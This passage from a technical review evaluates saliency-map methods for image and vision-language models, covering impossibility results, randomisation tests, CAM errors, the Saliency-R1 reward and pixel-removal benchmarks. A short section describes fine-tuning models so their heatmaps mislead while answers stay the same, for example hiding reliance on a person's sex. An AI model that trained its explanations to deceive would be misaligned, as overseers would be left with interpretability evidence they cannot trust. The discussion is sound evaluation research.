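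Two popular methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others. Many users prefer these methods to plain gradients because completeness seems to ensure that the scores account for the whole output.

Completeness ties the scores to a distant baseline, but users usually want to know how the model behaves near the image. For example, if a model's only input is the brightness of one pixel, currently 0.5, and the baseline is black, completeness requires the pixel's score to be $f(0.5)-f(0)$. The table shows three models that all output 0 for black and 1 at brightness 0.5.

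| Output at brightness 0.4 | Output at brightness 0.6 | Pixel's score | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 | Output rises |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | Output falls |

A score of 1 fits all three, so it can't show how the model would react. The proof extends this to many features by adding one-feature functions, since linearity lets each feature's score be set separately.

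The main theorem is about someone who uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the image, such as "rises" and "stays flat". Sensitivity is how reliably the decision detects one behaviour, and specificity is how reliably it recognises the other. In the worst case over all models in the class,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so it does as well as any rule based on the score.

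The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks easily satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour correctly.

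These results rule out two common inferences for such methods: that a positive score means increasing the feature will raise the output, and that a score of zero means the feature doesn't matter. Some SHAP maps of trained networks could still be useful, because training might favour networks whose scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this possibility by considering an average case instead of the worst case. For a simple family of one-input polynomials with a random coefficient, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

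The theorem applies only to methods that are both complete and linear, which excludes SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient is guaranteed to identify correctly whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues do not analyse Grad-CAM, but it is not complete in general. In the 2 by 2 example above, its scores add up to +4, while the logit is −4.

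On the networks its proof covers, HiResCAM's scores before the ReLU are complete if one treats the grid cells as features and zero activation as the baseline. The two proofs don't conflict, because everything after those grid cells is linear, a case the second assumption excludes. The network isn't linear from the pixels onward, but HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover pixels.

Methods that the theorem doesn't cover can also be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, then used attribution methods to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more, and whether changing the feature would have a large effect. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the five tabular datasets, but all the methods tested were close to random guessing on the three image datasets.

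SmoothGrad did poorly, but we can infer little from that about heatmaps as people use them. The experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature and sampled ten per image, whereas people look at regions. It used small convolutional networks that classified digits, clothes and tiny photographs. The noise may also have been too strong. If the paper's notation is literal, the standard deviation was about 32 per cent of the pixel range, well above the 10 to 20 per cent that Smilkov and colleagues recommend.

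The theorem shows how little a user can infer from the two requirements, both of which SHAP satisfies. Other papers sometimes overstate it. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry overlapping information. A complete ranking decides between every pair of features. Suppose two equally accurate networks read the same fact from different neighbouring patches. A faithful ranking must put a different patch first for each network, so it can't be stable, which would require the same ranking for both. The paper formalises its four-line proof in the proof checker Lean. The result limits what one map can show about all equally good models, but a map can still be faithful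 to one particular model.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to test it. For example, to find out whether a network's output depends on a watermark in an X-ray, one can change the watermark's pixels at random many times and observe the output, rather than compute a saliency map and check whether it highlights the watermark.

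Such a test can come with a guarantee if we know how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per cent when a pixel changes by 1 per cent, and that somewhere within a 5 per cent change of the pixel the output moves by 1 per cent. The output must then differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, so each random try has at least a one-in-five chance of detecting the effect, and 11 tries all miss it less than 9 per cent of the time. If the output never moves, the test never reports an effect.

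The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary independently. For ten pixels, under the same conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect over 90 per cent of the time. Testing all 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 this way would be infeasible. Real networks can also react far more sharply than the calculation assumes, which increases the number of runs further.

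A narrower question takes much less computation to answer. To find out whether the answer "red" depends on the colour of the hydrant's lower half, one can repaint that whole area in each of a few colours and rerun the model each time. This needs no gradients, so it also works on commercial models that accept only prompts. The result applies only to the colours tried. A model that still answers "red" when the lower half is grey may answer "green" when that half is green.

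## Controlled tests: randomised weights, planted shortcuts and trained saliency maps

Experimenters can test a saliency method by setting up a case where they already know part of the correct map. For example, if they replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, its maps should change. If a network has no access to the bottom of an image, its maps should not highlight that part. Such tests can expose a bad method, but they can't prove that a method is good, because a map can get the known part right and the rest wrong.

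### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised a trained network's weights one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 steps. At each step they compared the new saliency map with the original, both by eye and with several measures of similarity. If a method produces nearly the same map for a network with random weights, it cannot help find faults in the trained one.

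In their other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. On new images the network does no better than guessing, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. In the weight test, both failing methods' maps barely changed however many layers were randomised.

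For Integrated Gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the image, the test result depends on whether the comparison includes signs. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the maps before and after randomisation stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. If two pixels score 3 and −2 before randomisation and −3 and 2 afterwards, all the evidence has reversed, but a map of absolute values is unchanged. The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the photograph shows through even when the gradients are random.

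Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Its ImageNet scores on one of the similarity measures, structural similarity, were among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so any two of them share large areas that look alike.

SmoothGrad maps changed substantially in the label test. They also changed in the weight test, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that reviews these results, notes that they then resembled the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

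Adebayo and colleagues explain where such edges come from. Consider a network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel $p$ is

$$g(p)=\sum_{d} w_d\,a(p+d)$$

where $d$ runs over the nine positions in the filter, and $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, $a$ is the same at all nine positions, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At the edge of an object, $a$ changes from one position to the next, and the gradient changes with it. The outline therefore appears even when $w$ is random. A viewer who sees a crisp outline of a bird can easily take it as a sign that the network recognised the bird.

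### Why noisy maps score well

The similarity scores tempt people to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that maps should depend on a network's weights, but they argue against this ranking. Structural similarity contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

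where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have an expected covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero. In this test, low similarity counts as success. A "method" that ignored the network and printed fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which helps to explain why they do so well.

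The second objection is that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake surface, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the patch should stay dark. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a randomised layer adds up two groups with the same number of activations, and the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By a theorem in the paper, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3 per cent.

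Skip connections have a similar effect. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, in which each block adds its output to its input, and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes often remained strongly correlated with the original ones. In those cases, a map that changed completely would have misrepresented a network that had changed only a little. Transformers also add each layer's output to its input, so randomising one layer of a vision-language model may leave much of its computation intact.

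The paper's other evidence is harder to interpret. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation did poorly in the randomisation test but beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test. The occlusion test replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. Binder and colleagues take this gap as evidence that randomisation tests are a bad way to rank methods. But most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that always marked the most prominent object would also do well at occlusion, whatever the network had learned. I therefore don't think the gap is strong evidence that guided backpropagation shows what a network has learned.

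They soundly advise using randomisation as a pass-or-fail test and not comparing the scores of methods that pass. They also cite earlier work in which the same method did well or badly depending on the network and the task, so passing on Inception v3 doesn't show that a method would pass on LLaVA.

### Randomisation tests on transformers

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the step-by-step weight randomisation test on HiT, a transformer designed so that its predictions can be interpreted patch by patch. HiT's maps changed strongly when its weights were randomised. This supports HiT's maps, but most people want to explain transformers that weren't designed to be interpretable.

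Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested standard Vision Transformers and convolutional networks on photographs of cats and dogs. They randomised the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and measured the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new saliency maps. In a second test, they shuffled the image's pixels, which destroys every shape in it, and measured the distance between the maps from before and after.

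| Model | Gradient, random weights | Grad-CAM, random weights | Gradient, shuffled pixels | Grad-CAM, shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.788 | 0.619 | 0.007 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.890 | 0.575 | 0.010 | 0.101 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.832 | 0.693 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.785 | 0.571 | 0.020 | 0.000 |

Grad-CAM passes the weight-randomisation test on both transformers, although its maps change less than the gradient maps do. But scrambling the whole image did not measurably change the Grad-CAM maps. Either the maps stayed the same or their values were so small that any change rounded to zero.

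The likely cause is the choice of layer. Cedro and Chlebus took the activations from a normalisation step after the last attention step. At that point patch tokens can no longer affect the output, so averaging the gradients over them gives a blank map. If the average includes the class token, the map is faint but not blank. Randomising the network still changes this map, because the patch tokens change too.

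A map can therefore pass the weight test even if it shows activations that have no effect on the answer. The same goes for CAM-style maps from LLaVA's last layer, which would change completely if someone randomised the output matrix.

### A network that cannot see part of the image

The randomisation tests check whether a map changes, but not whether it highlights the right places. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which some highlights are certain to be wrong. They started from VGG16, a convolutional network whose last feature maps form a 14 by 14 grid, and permanently zeroed all connections from the bottom nine rows of that grid to later layers. They then trained the network on ImageNet, where its five best guesses included the correct class 87.0 per cent of the time (top-5 accuracy).

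The bottom nine of the grid's 14 rows, almost two thirds of it, have no influence on the output. The part of the photograph that cannot affect the output is much smaller, a strip 54 pixels high (24 per cent of the image), because each cell in the top five rows depends on a wide area of pixels that extends well below the cell. Taimeskhanov and colleagues count only highlights in this strip as errors, which is lenient because a highlight anywhere in the bottom nine rows marks a cell with no influence.

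To make errors easy to spot, they created images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden strip. Most CAM methods also highlighted the hidden strip.

An example with two cells shows why. Suppose a connected cell has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 2, and a disconnected cell in the same feature map has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and gives the cells scores of 1 and 3, so the cell the network cannot use appears brighter. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives scores of 2 and 0.

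Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a simpler network with random weights, one convolutional layer and a linear classifier that ignores the lower half of the grid. With $V$ filters, where $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score of any cell $p$ is at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps, $h' \times w'$ their size after pooling, $\tau$ the spread of the random weights, and $m$ the patch of pixels that the filters cover at $p$. The bound is positive wherever that patch isn't completely black, even if the classifier can't use the cell.

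The theorem is weaker than it sounds. With random weights, the sum inside Grad-CAM's ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive everywhere, including in the upper half of the grid. The trained network is better evidence because people use Grad-CAM to explain trained networks.

Cutting connections near the output would not hide the bottom of the image from a transformer, because attention in earlier layers can carry information from those patches to the others. Hiding them would require stopping all other tokens from attending to them in every layer. The hidden patches would still have their own activations, but any method that highlighted them would be wrong.

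### Planted shortcuts

People often use saliency maps to check whether a model relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then measured whether explanations would reveal the shortcut to someone who didn't know what it was. They tested saliency maps and similar attribution methods, methods that look for human-defined concepts, and methods that rank training examples by influence.

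None of these was effective when the shortcut was unknown, and they did especially badly on shortcuts without a visible shape, such as a blurred background. On a saliency map, a bright spot over a mark in the corner looks suspicious. But blur covers the whole background, so even a perfectly faithful map would only show that the background mattered. The viewer would still have to guess whether the model had used the blur, the grass or the colour of the sky.

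The attribution methods also produced false alarms, pointing to a shortcut in models that didn't rely on it. This is the more damaging result, because a highlight on a hospital mark then doesn't prove that the model uses the mark. The maps were more useful in the Grad-CAM paper's doctor and nurse example, but there the researchers followed them up by counting men and women in the training images and retraining the network.

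*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, and its subtitle reverses the earlier paper's title by suggesting that some explanations "may be effective". It evaluates a method by how much its explanations differ between models with a shortcut and models without one. The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because maps may differ measurably between the two groups of models even when nobody could spot the shortcut from a single map. But someone who suspects a problem in a single model usually has no copy without the problem to compare it with.

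### Changing the map without changing the answers

In 2019, Juyeon Heo and colleagues deliberately made saliency maps misleading, which none of the tests described so far had tried to do. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this line of work as fine-tuning a model with a loss function designed to make its Grad-CAM maps unreliable. Heo's team changed the maps with almost no change in accuracy.

The network with the hidden strip shows one way this can happen. The activations in its disconnected cells do not affect the output, but Grad-CAM still includes them in the map. Ordinary networks have fewer completely unused activations, but they have many that matter little, and training can alter those to produce a chosen map. Two models can therefore give almost the same answers and have very different heatmaps. A company could in principle train a model so that its heatmaps hide its dependence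 on, say, a person's sex.

The same possibility is a problem for anyone who trains a model towards better-looking maps with good intentions.

### How Saliency-R1 turns a map into a reward

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) train vision-language models to reason about the parts of an image that people have marked as relevant. Training requires a saliency map for every response, so they keep computation low by deriving each map from the residual stream without gradients.

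The final state of the token that predicts the next word is a sum of everything the layers have added to it. The attention layers' share of that sum splits further into one term for each earlier token. Multiplying such a term by the output weights $w_v$ of a word $v$ gives the amount that token $p$ added directly to the word's logit:

$$c_p=\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\alpha^{l}_{j,p}\;w_v\cdot\big(W^{l}_{O,j}W^{l}_{V,j}\,h^{l-1}_p\big)$$

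Here $\alpha^{l}_{j,p}$ is the attention weight that the predicting token gives to token $p$ in head $j$ of layer $l$, $h_p^{l-1}$ is the state of token $p$ entering that layer, and the two matrices turn this state into what the head passes on. If the attention weight is 0.3 and the vector in brackets would raise the logit of "red" by 4, that head contributes 1.2. The method adds up these contributions for each image token and sets negative totals to zero. (The full version also rescales them to account for the model's normalisation steps.)

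This decomposition leaves out what the MLPs add, because the sum cannot be used to trace that contribution to particular tokens. It also leaves out information that reached the word through other tokens. Gong and colleagues concede that gradient-based maps may be more faithful, but cite earlier work in which indirect contributions were minor. That earlier work is hard to reconcile with the results for VTRACE, which scored clearly better when it followed indirect paths through the written reasoning.

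They do take the written reasoning into account when they build the map for a whole response. For each head in each layer, they multiply the attention weights between image and reasoning by those between reasoning and answer:

$$\tilde{A}_{\text{image→answer}}=A_{\text{image→reasoning}}\;A_{\text{reasoning→answer}}$$

They substitute the result for $\alpha$ in the formula above and add up the maps of all the answer tokens. The aim is to show only image information that reached the answer through the reasoning. But the product multiplies two steps in the same layer, and information can't take both steps there because a reasoning token's state must contain the image information before an answer token can draw on it. The second step therefore has to happen in a later layer. Gong and colleagues call the procedure heuristic, and the product is best read as a rough index of two kinds of attention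 occurring together.

The saliency reward is the share of the map that falls inside a box that people drew around the relevant part of the image:

$$R_{\text{saliency}}=\frac{\text{sum of the map inside the box}}{\text{sum of the map over the whole image}}$$

The total reward adds one point for a correct answer, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If two correct, well-formatted responses have 20 and 50 per cent of their maps inside the box, they get 2.2 and 2.5 points, and the model learns to write more like the second. A well-formatted wrong answer can get at most 2 points, which is no more than a well-formatted correct answer gets with none of its map inside the box.

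Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, first on 272,881 examples of written reasoning and then with the rewards on 8,080 questions with boxes.

### What the map method scored

To test the map method itself, they used deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the likelihood of the model's response falls. Insertion adds those pixels to a blank image and measures how far the likelihood rises. Scores are scaled so that 100 is the likelihood with the full image and 0 is the likelihood with a blank one, so a better map has a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score. The results below are for captions of 1,000 COCO photographs, with 5, 15 and 30 per cent of the pixels removed or added.

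| Map | Deletion 5% | Deletion 15% | Deletion 30% | Insertion 5% | Insertion 15% | Insertion 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM and Grad-CAM | 86.19 | 82.44 | 78.34 | −0.10 | 2.47 | 28.02 |
| Raw attention | 84.44 | 78.90 | 73.50 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 15.95 |
| Attention rollout | 84.75 | 71.57 | 58.48 | −0.11 | 0.03 | 38.43 |
| AttnLRP | 76.42 | 64.22 | 52.92 | −0.06 | 12.10 | 45.67 |
| Token Activation Map | 83.91 | 79.33 | 73.29 | 0.02 | 23.54 | 45.24 |
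| Saliency-R1's map | 70.96 | 59.45 | 50.34 | 0.06 | 14.39 | 45.22 |

AttnLRP passes relevance scores backwards through the transformer. Saliency-R1's map did best at every level of deletion here and came first in 11 of 18 comparisons across three datasets, which is a good result for a method that needs so little compute. CAM and Grad-CAM have identical scores in all the tests, which suggests that Gong and colleagues computed both at the last layer, where the two methods give the same map. The comparison therefore probably doesn't test Grad-CAM in the middle layers, where LLaVA-CAM's maps were most focused.

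All these scores come from the original 3-billion-parameter model, before any reward training. They support the map as a description of that model, but do not show that the map still describes a model that has been trained to score well on it.

### Does the reward change what the model uses?

Gong and colleagues say their training makes the model's reasoning more faithful, meaning that the written reasoning draws on the relevant part of the image. That is a reasonable goal, but they measure it by how well the saliency map agrees with a human-drawn box, which is a measure of plausibility. The score would rise if the model relied more on the boxed region, but it would also rise if the map moved toward the box while the model's reliance on that region stayed the same.

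The second outcome is a real risk because, according to the paper's appendix, the reinforcement learning stage adjusts only the query and value projections of the attention layers. The queries help determine the attention weights, and the value projection appears directly in the formula for $c_p$, so training changes quantities used to compute the map. However, the reward is only a score for each response, whereas a loss function defined on the map would optimise the map directly.

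The wording of a model's reasoning can also change the saliency map. The model trained only on written examples produced long, repetitive reasoning, which Gong and colleagues think diluted its attention to the important regions. The final model writes more concisely, so part of its higher score may come from leaving out sentences about the background.

The table compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. The first column shows average accuracy over nine of the ten benchmarks, excluding MME because it uses a different scale. The last column shows how much of the map fell inside the boxes on test images.

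| Training | Average accuracy | SalBench | Map inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 65.1 | 49.1 | 19.3% |
| Written examples | 66.0 | 57.1 | 23.7% |
| Examples, then accuracy and format rewards | 67.1 | 56.5 | 25.3% |
| Examples, then all three rewards | 68.6 | 63.7 | 30.1% |
| Saliency reward only | 68.0 | 61.5 | not reported |

The third row is the right control because it differs from the fourth only in lacking the saliency reward. The reward added about 1.5 points of accuracy over this control. More than half of that gain comes from one benchmark, SalBench, which tests whether the model can find the odd one out among similar objects. Without SalBench, the average gain is about 0.8 points, and the paper reports no error bars. Ordinary training alone (the third row) moved 6 percentage points of the map into the boxes, and the saliency reward moved another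 5.

The bottom row is the strongest sign that the reward changed more than the saliency map. This version was never rewarded for correct answers, yet it scored higher on average than the one trained with accuracy and format rewards, so something useful must have changed in how it produces answers. It may rely more on the boxed region, or it may have learned to mention the object the question is about.

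The experiments with other maps make it hard to credit these gains to the map's faithfulness. When Gong and colleagues used raw attention as the reward, the average was 67.8, above the control, although raw attention was among the worst maps in the deletion and insertion tests. Their own direct-contribution map did well on deletion, but when they used it for only the answer tokens or only the reasoning tokens, without multiplying the two kinds of attention, the average was 66.6 in both cases, below the control.

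In the most relevant experiment, Gong and colleagues added random noise to the images, either inside or outside the boxes, at two strengths, and measured accuracy again. The table below shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. It follows the most likely reading of their results, in which stronger noise always reduces accuracy more.

| Noise | Original model | Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the box, weaker | 10.0 | 16.4 |
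| Inside the box, stronger | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Outside the box, weaker | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Outside the box, stronger | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Noise inside the boxes hurt the trained model, Saliency-R1, considerably more than the original model. Saliency-R1 was 3.6 points better on clean images but 2.8 and 1.6 points worse with this noise, which is hard to explain if training changed only the map. The paper also reports that Saliency-R1 suffered less from background noise, but in the paper's own figures it lost at least as much accuracy as the original model in all four conditions.

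So the trained model probably does depend more on the boxed regions. But the experiment can't show whether the saliency reward is responsible, because it compares Saliency-R1 only with the original model. The version trained with accuracy and format rewards also put more of its map inside the boxes, and it may have become more sensitive to noise there too. Running the noise test on that version would answer the question. If it lost just as much accuracy as Saliency-R1, the extra 5 percentage points inside the boxes would be a change in the map alone.

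## Removing and restoring the highlighted pixels

To compute deletion and insertion scores, researchers damage or restore an image's pixels in the order a saliency map ranks them, whereas the noise test on Saliency-R1 damaged regions that people had marked. If the map is faithful, the top-ranked pixels should matter most to the output. Most removal results reported so far, including those for VTRACE and Saliency-R1's own map, are versions of these two scores.

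### How deletion and insertion work

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed both scores in *RISE* because a faithful map can score poorly against human annotations when the network relies on the background.

To compute the deletion score, researchers remove the pixels a map ranks highest in small steps, record the class probability after each step, and take the area under the resulting curve. Suppose a network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph, and one map ranks the fish first while another ranks the background first.

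| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Background first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.31 and 0.64. A lower area is better when pixels are removed, so the first map does better. Insertion starts from an image without detail and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a higher area is better. If restoring the fish takes the probability from 0 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the insertion score is 0.69.

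Petsiuk and colleagues removed pixels by setting them to a constant value, but they started insertion from a blurred photograph. Pixels restored to a blank canvas have sharp outlines, and a network might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Blurring avoids this, and it raised every method's insertion score. Blurring doesn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

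The mapping method in the same paper, also called RISE, covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. On the convolutional network ResNet-50, it scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Both RISE and the two scores rely on masking the image, so some advantage for RISE is unsurprising.

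Raw scores are hard to compare across networks. In tests by Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet-50 had better insertion scores than VGG16, but its deletion scores were worse for every method. They nonetheless describe ResNet-50's scores as better and attribute this to its being the better classifier. A more confident network starts from a higher probability, which tends to raise the area under both the insertion and deletion curves. Many later papers therefore rescale the output, as Gong and colleagues did for Saliency-R1.

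The two tests also favour different kinds of map. Deletion begins near the original photograph, while insertion begins far from it. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. It recommends deletion, the test on which its own method did best. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) also prefers deletion and adds that the first few steps largely determine either score. RISE led by a wide margin in that paper's insertion results.

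### Unfamiliar images and retraining

Replacing the highlighted pixels with grey produces an image unlike those in a normal training set. If the class probability then falls, the network may have lost important evidence, or it may be responding to the unfamiliar grey patches.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was therefore still there, and more than four fifths of the original drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images.

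Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a network from scratch on the modified images and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means a better map.

An artificial dataset shows why retraining matters. Each example had 16 numbers, of which only four carried information about the label, and the experimenters ranked the 12 useless ones first. When they removed numbers in that order without retraining the model, accuracy dropped quickly, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless numbers were gone.

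ROAR takes an enormous amount of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, which required 2,700 training runs, five on each of 540 modified datasets. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared only eight methods and still had to use the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. Applying ROAR to LLaVA would mean retraining a model with billions of parameters for every mapping method and every level of removal.

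The results were poor for the best-known methods. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies, did no better either, and for plain gradients and Integrated Gradients it was often worse than a single map. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the copies. For a gradient $g$ that varies from copy to copy,

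$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \text{Var}(g)$$

SmoothGrad-Squared computes the left side, VarGrad computes the last term, and SmoothGrad computes only $\mathbb{E}[g]$. Where the gradient flips between +3 and −3, SmoothGrad gives 0 and the other two give 9. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad therefore find pixels to which the output is sensitive in either direction, but their maps lose the sign and are no longer the gradient of a smoothed model. Hooker and colleagues also note that the public SmoothGrad code squared the gradients by default, so some published "SmoothGrad" maps may be SmoothGrad-Squared maps.

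ROAR has a deeper limitation, because it tests a newly trained network rather than the one the map explains. Suppose a network recognises dogs only by their faces, and a faithful map highlights the face. After the faces are removed, a new network can learn to recognise dogs by their bodies, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem of redundant evidence and remove different fractions of the pixels to look for a sudden drop in accuracy. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, if the removed pixels exactly cover a bird, the network can recognise the bird from the shape of the gap.

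### Why blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels without using the model. On bird photographs from the CUB-200 dataset, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71 per cent accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 per cent. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the figures were 62 and 5 per cent respectively. A large rectangle can hide the bird completely, whereas scattered holes leave enough pixels to reconstruct it.

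A map that removes compact regions can therefore do well in ROAR for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring existing maps. Write $A$ for the map, $X$ for the image, $Z$ for the model and mapping method, and $k$ for a transformation that uses only the map. A standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality, implies

$$I(Z;\,k(A)\mid X)\ \le\ I(Z;\,A\mid X)$$

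where $I$ measures how much the map reveals about the model for a given image. Blurring cannot add such information. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. On ROAD, a variant of ROAR with a different removal procedure, the counts were 78 and 76. Some of the improvements were small, and the comparisons share datasets and methods, so they are not 81 independent confirmations. The direction is still clear.

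Their proof that a score can improve while a map loses all information about the model uses an example with only two pixels. Suppose the label is the value of the first pixel, and the map ranks the first pixel highest for one model and the second pixel highest for another. Removing the top-ranked pixel then deletes the information about the label only for the first model. If the map instead ranks the first pixel highest for both models, removing the top-ranked pixel deletes that information in both cases. The score improves, although the map no longer depends on the model.

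Smoothing made no consistent difference to Grad-CAM, probably because its maps are already smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had suggested that this smoothness helped Grad-CAM in ROAR. When the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, the small difference between the two methods disappeared.

The same bias may have helped the methods that scored best in the original ROAR experiments. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Their control removed random single pixels, which Song and colleagues show is easy to beat, and a random rectangle would have been harder to beat.

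### Removing patches inside a transformer

Transformers allow patches to be removed more cleanly, by stopping all other tokens from attending to them. A removed patch then contributes nothing, and no artificial colour takes its place. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared this attention masking with painting over patches in breast MRI scans. The classifier, built on a Vision Transformer, labelled scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is rollout with attention weighted by gradients.

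| Ranking of patches | Black fill | White fill | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When removed patches are filled with black, every method scores about the same as random removal. The fill was darker than anything in the test scans and probably disrupted the classifier so much that it hardly mattered which patches were covered. With attention masking, the methods' scores differ clearly. A researcher who used only black patches might have concluded that all of these maps were worthless.

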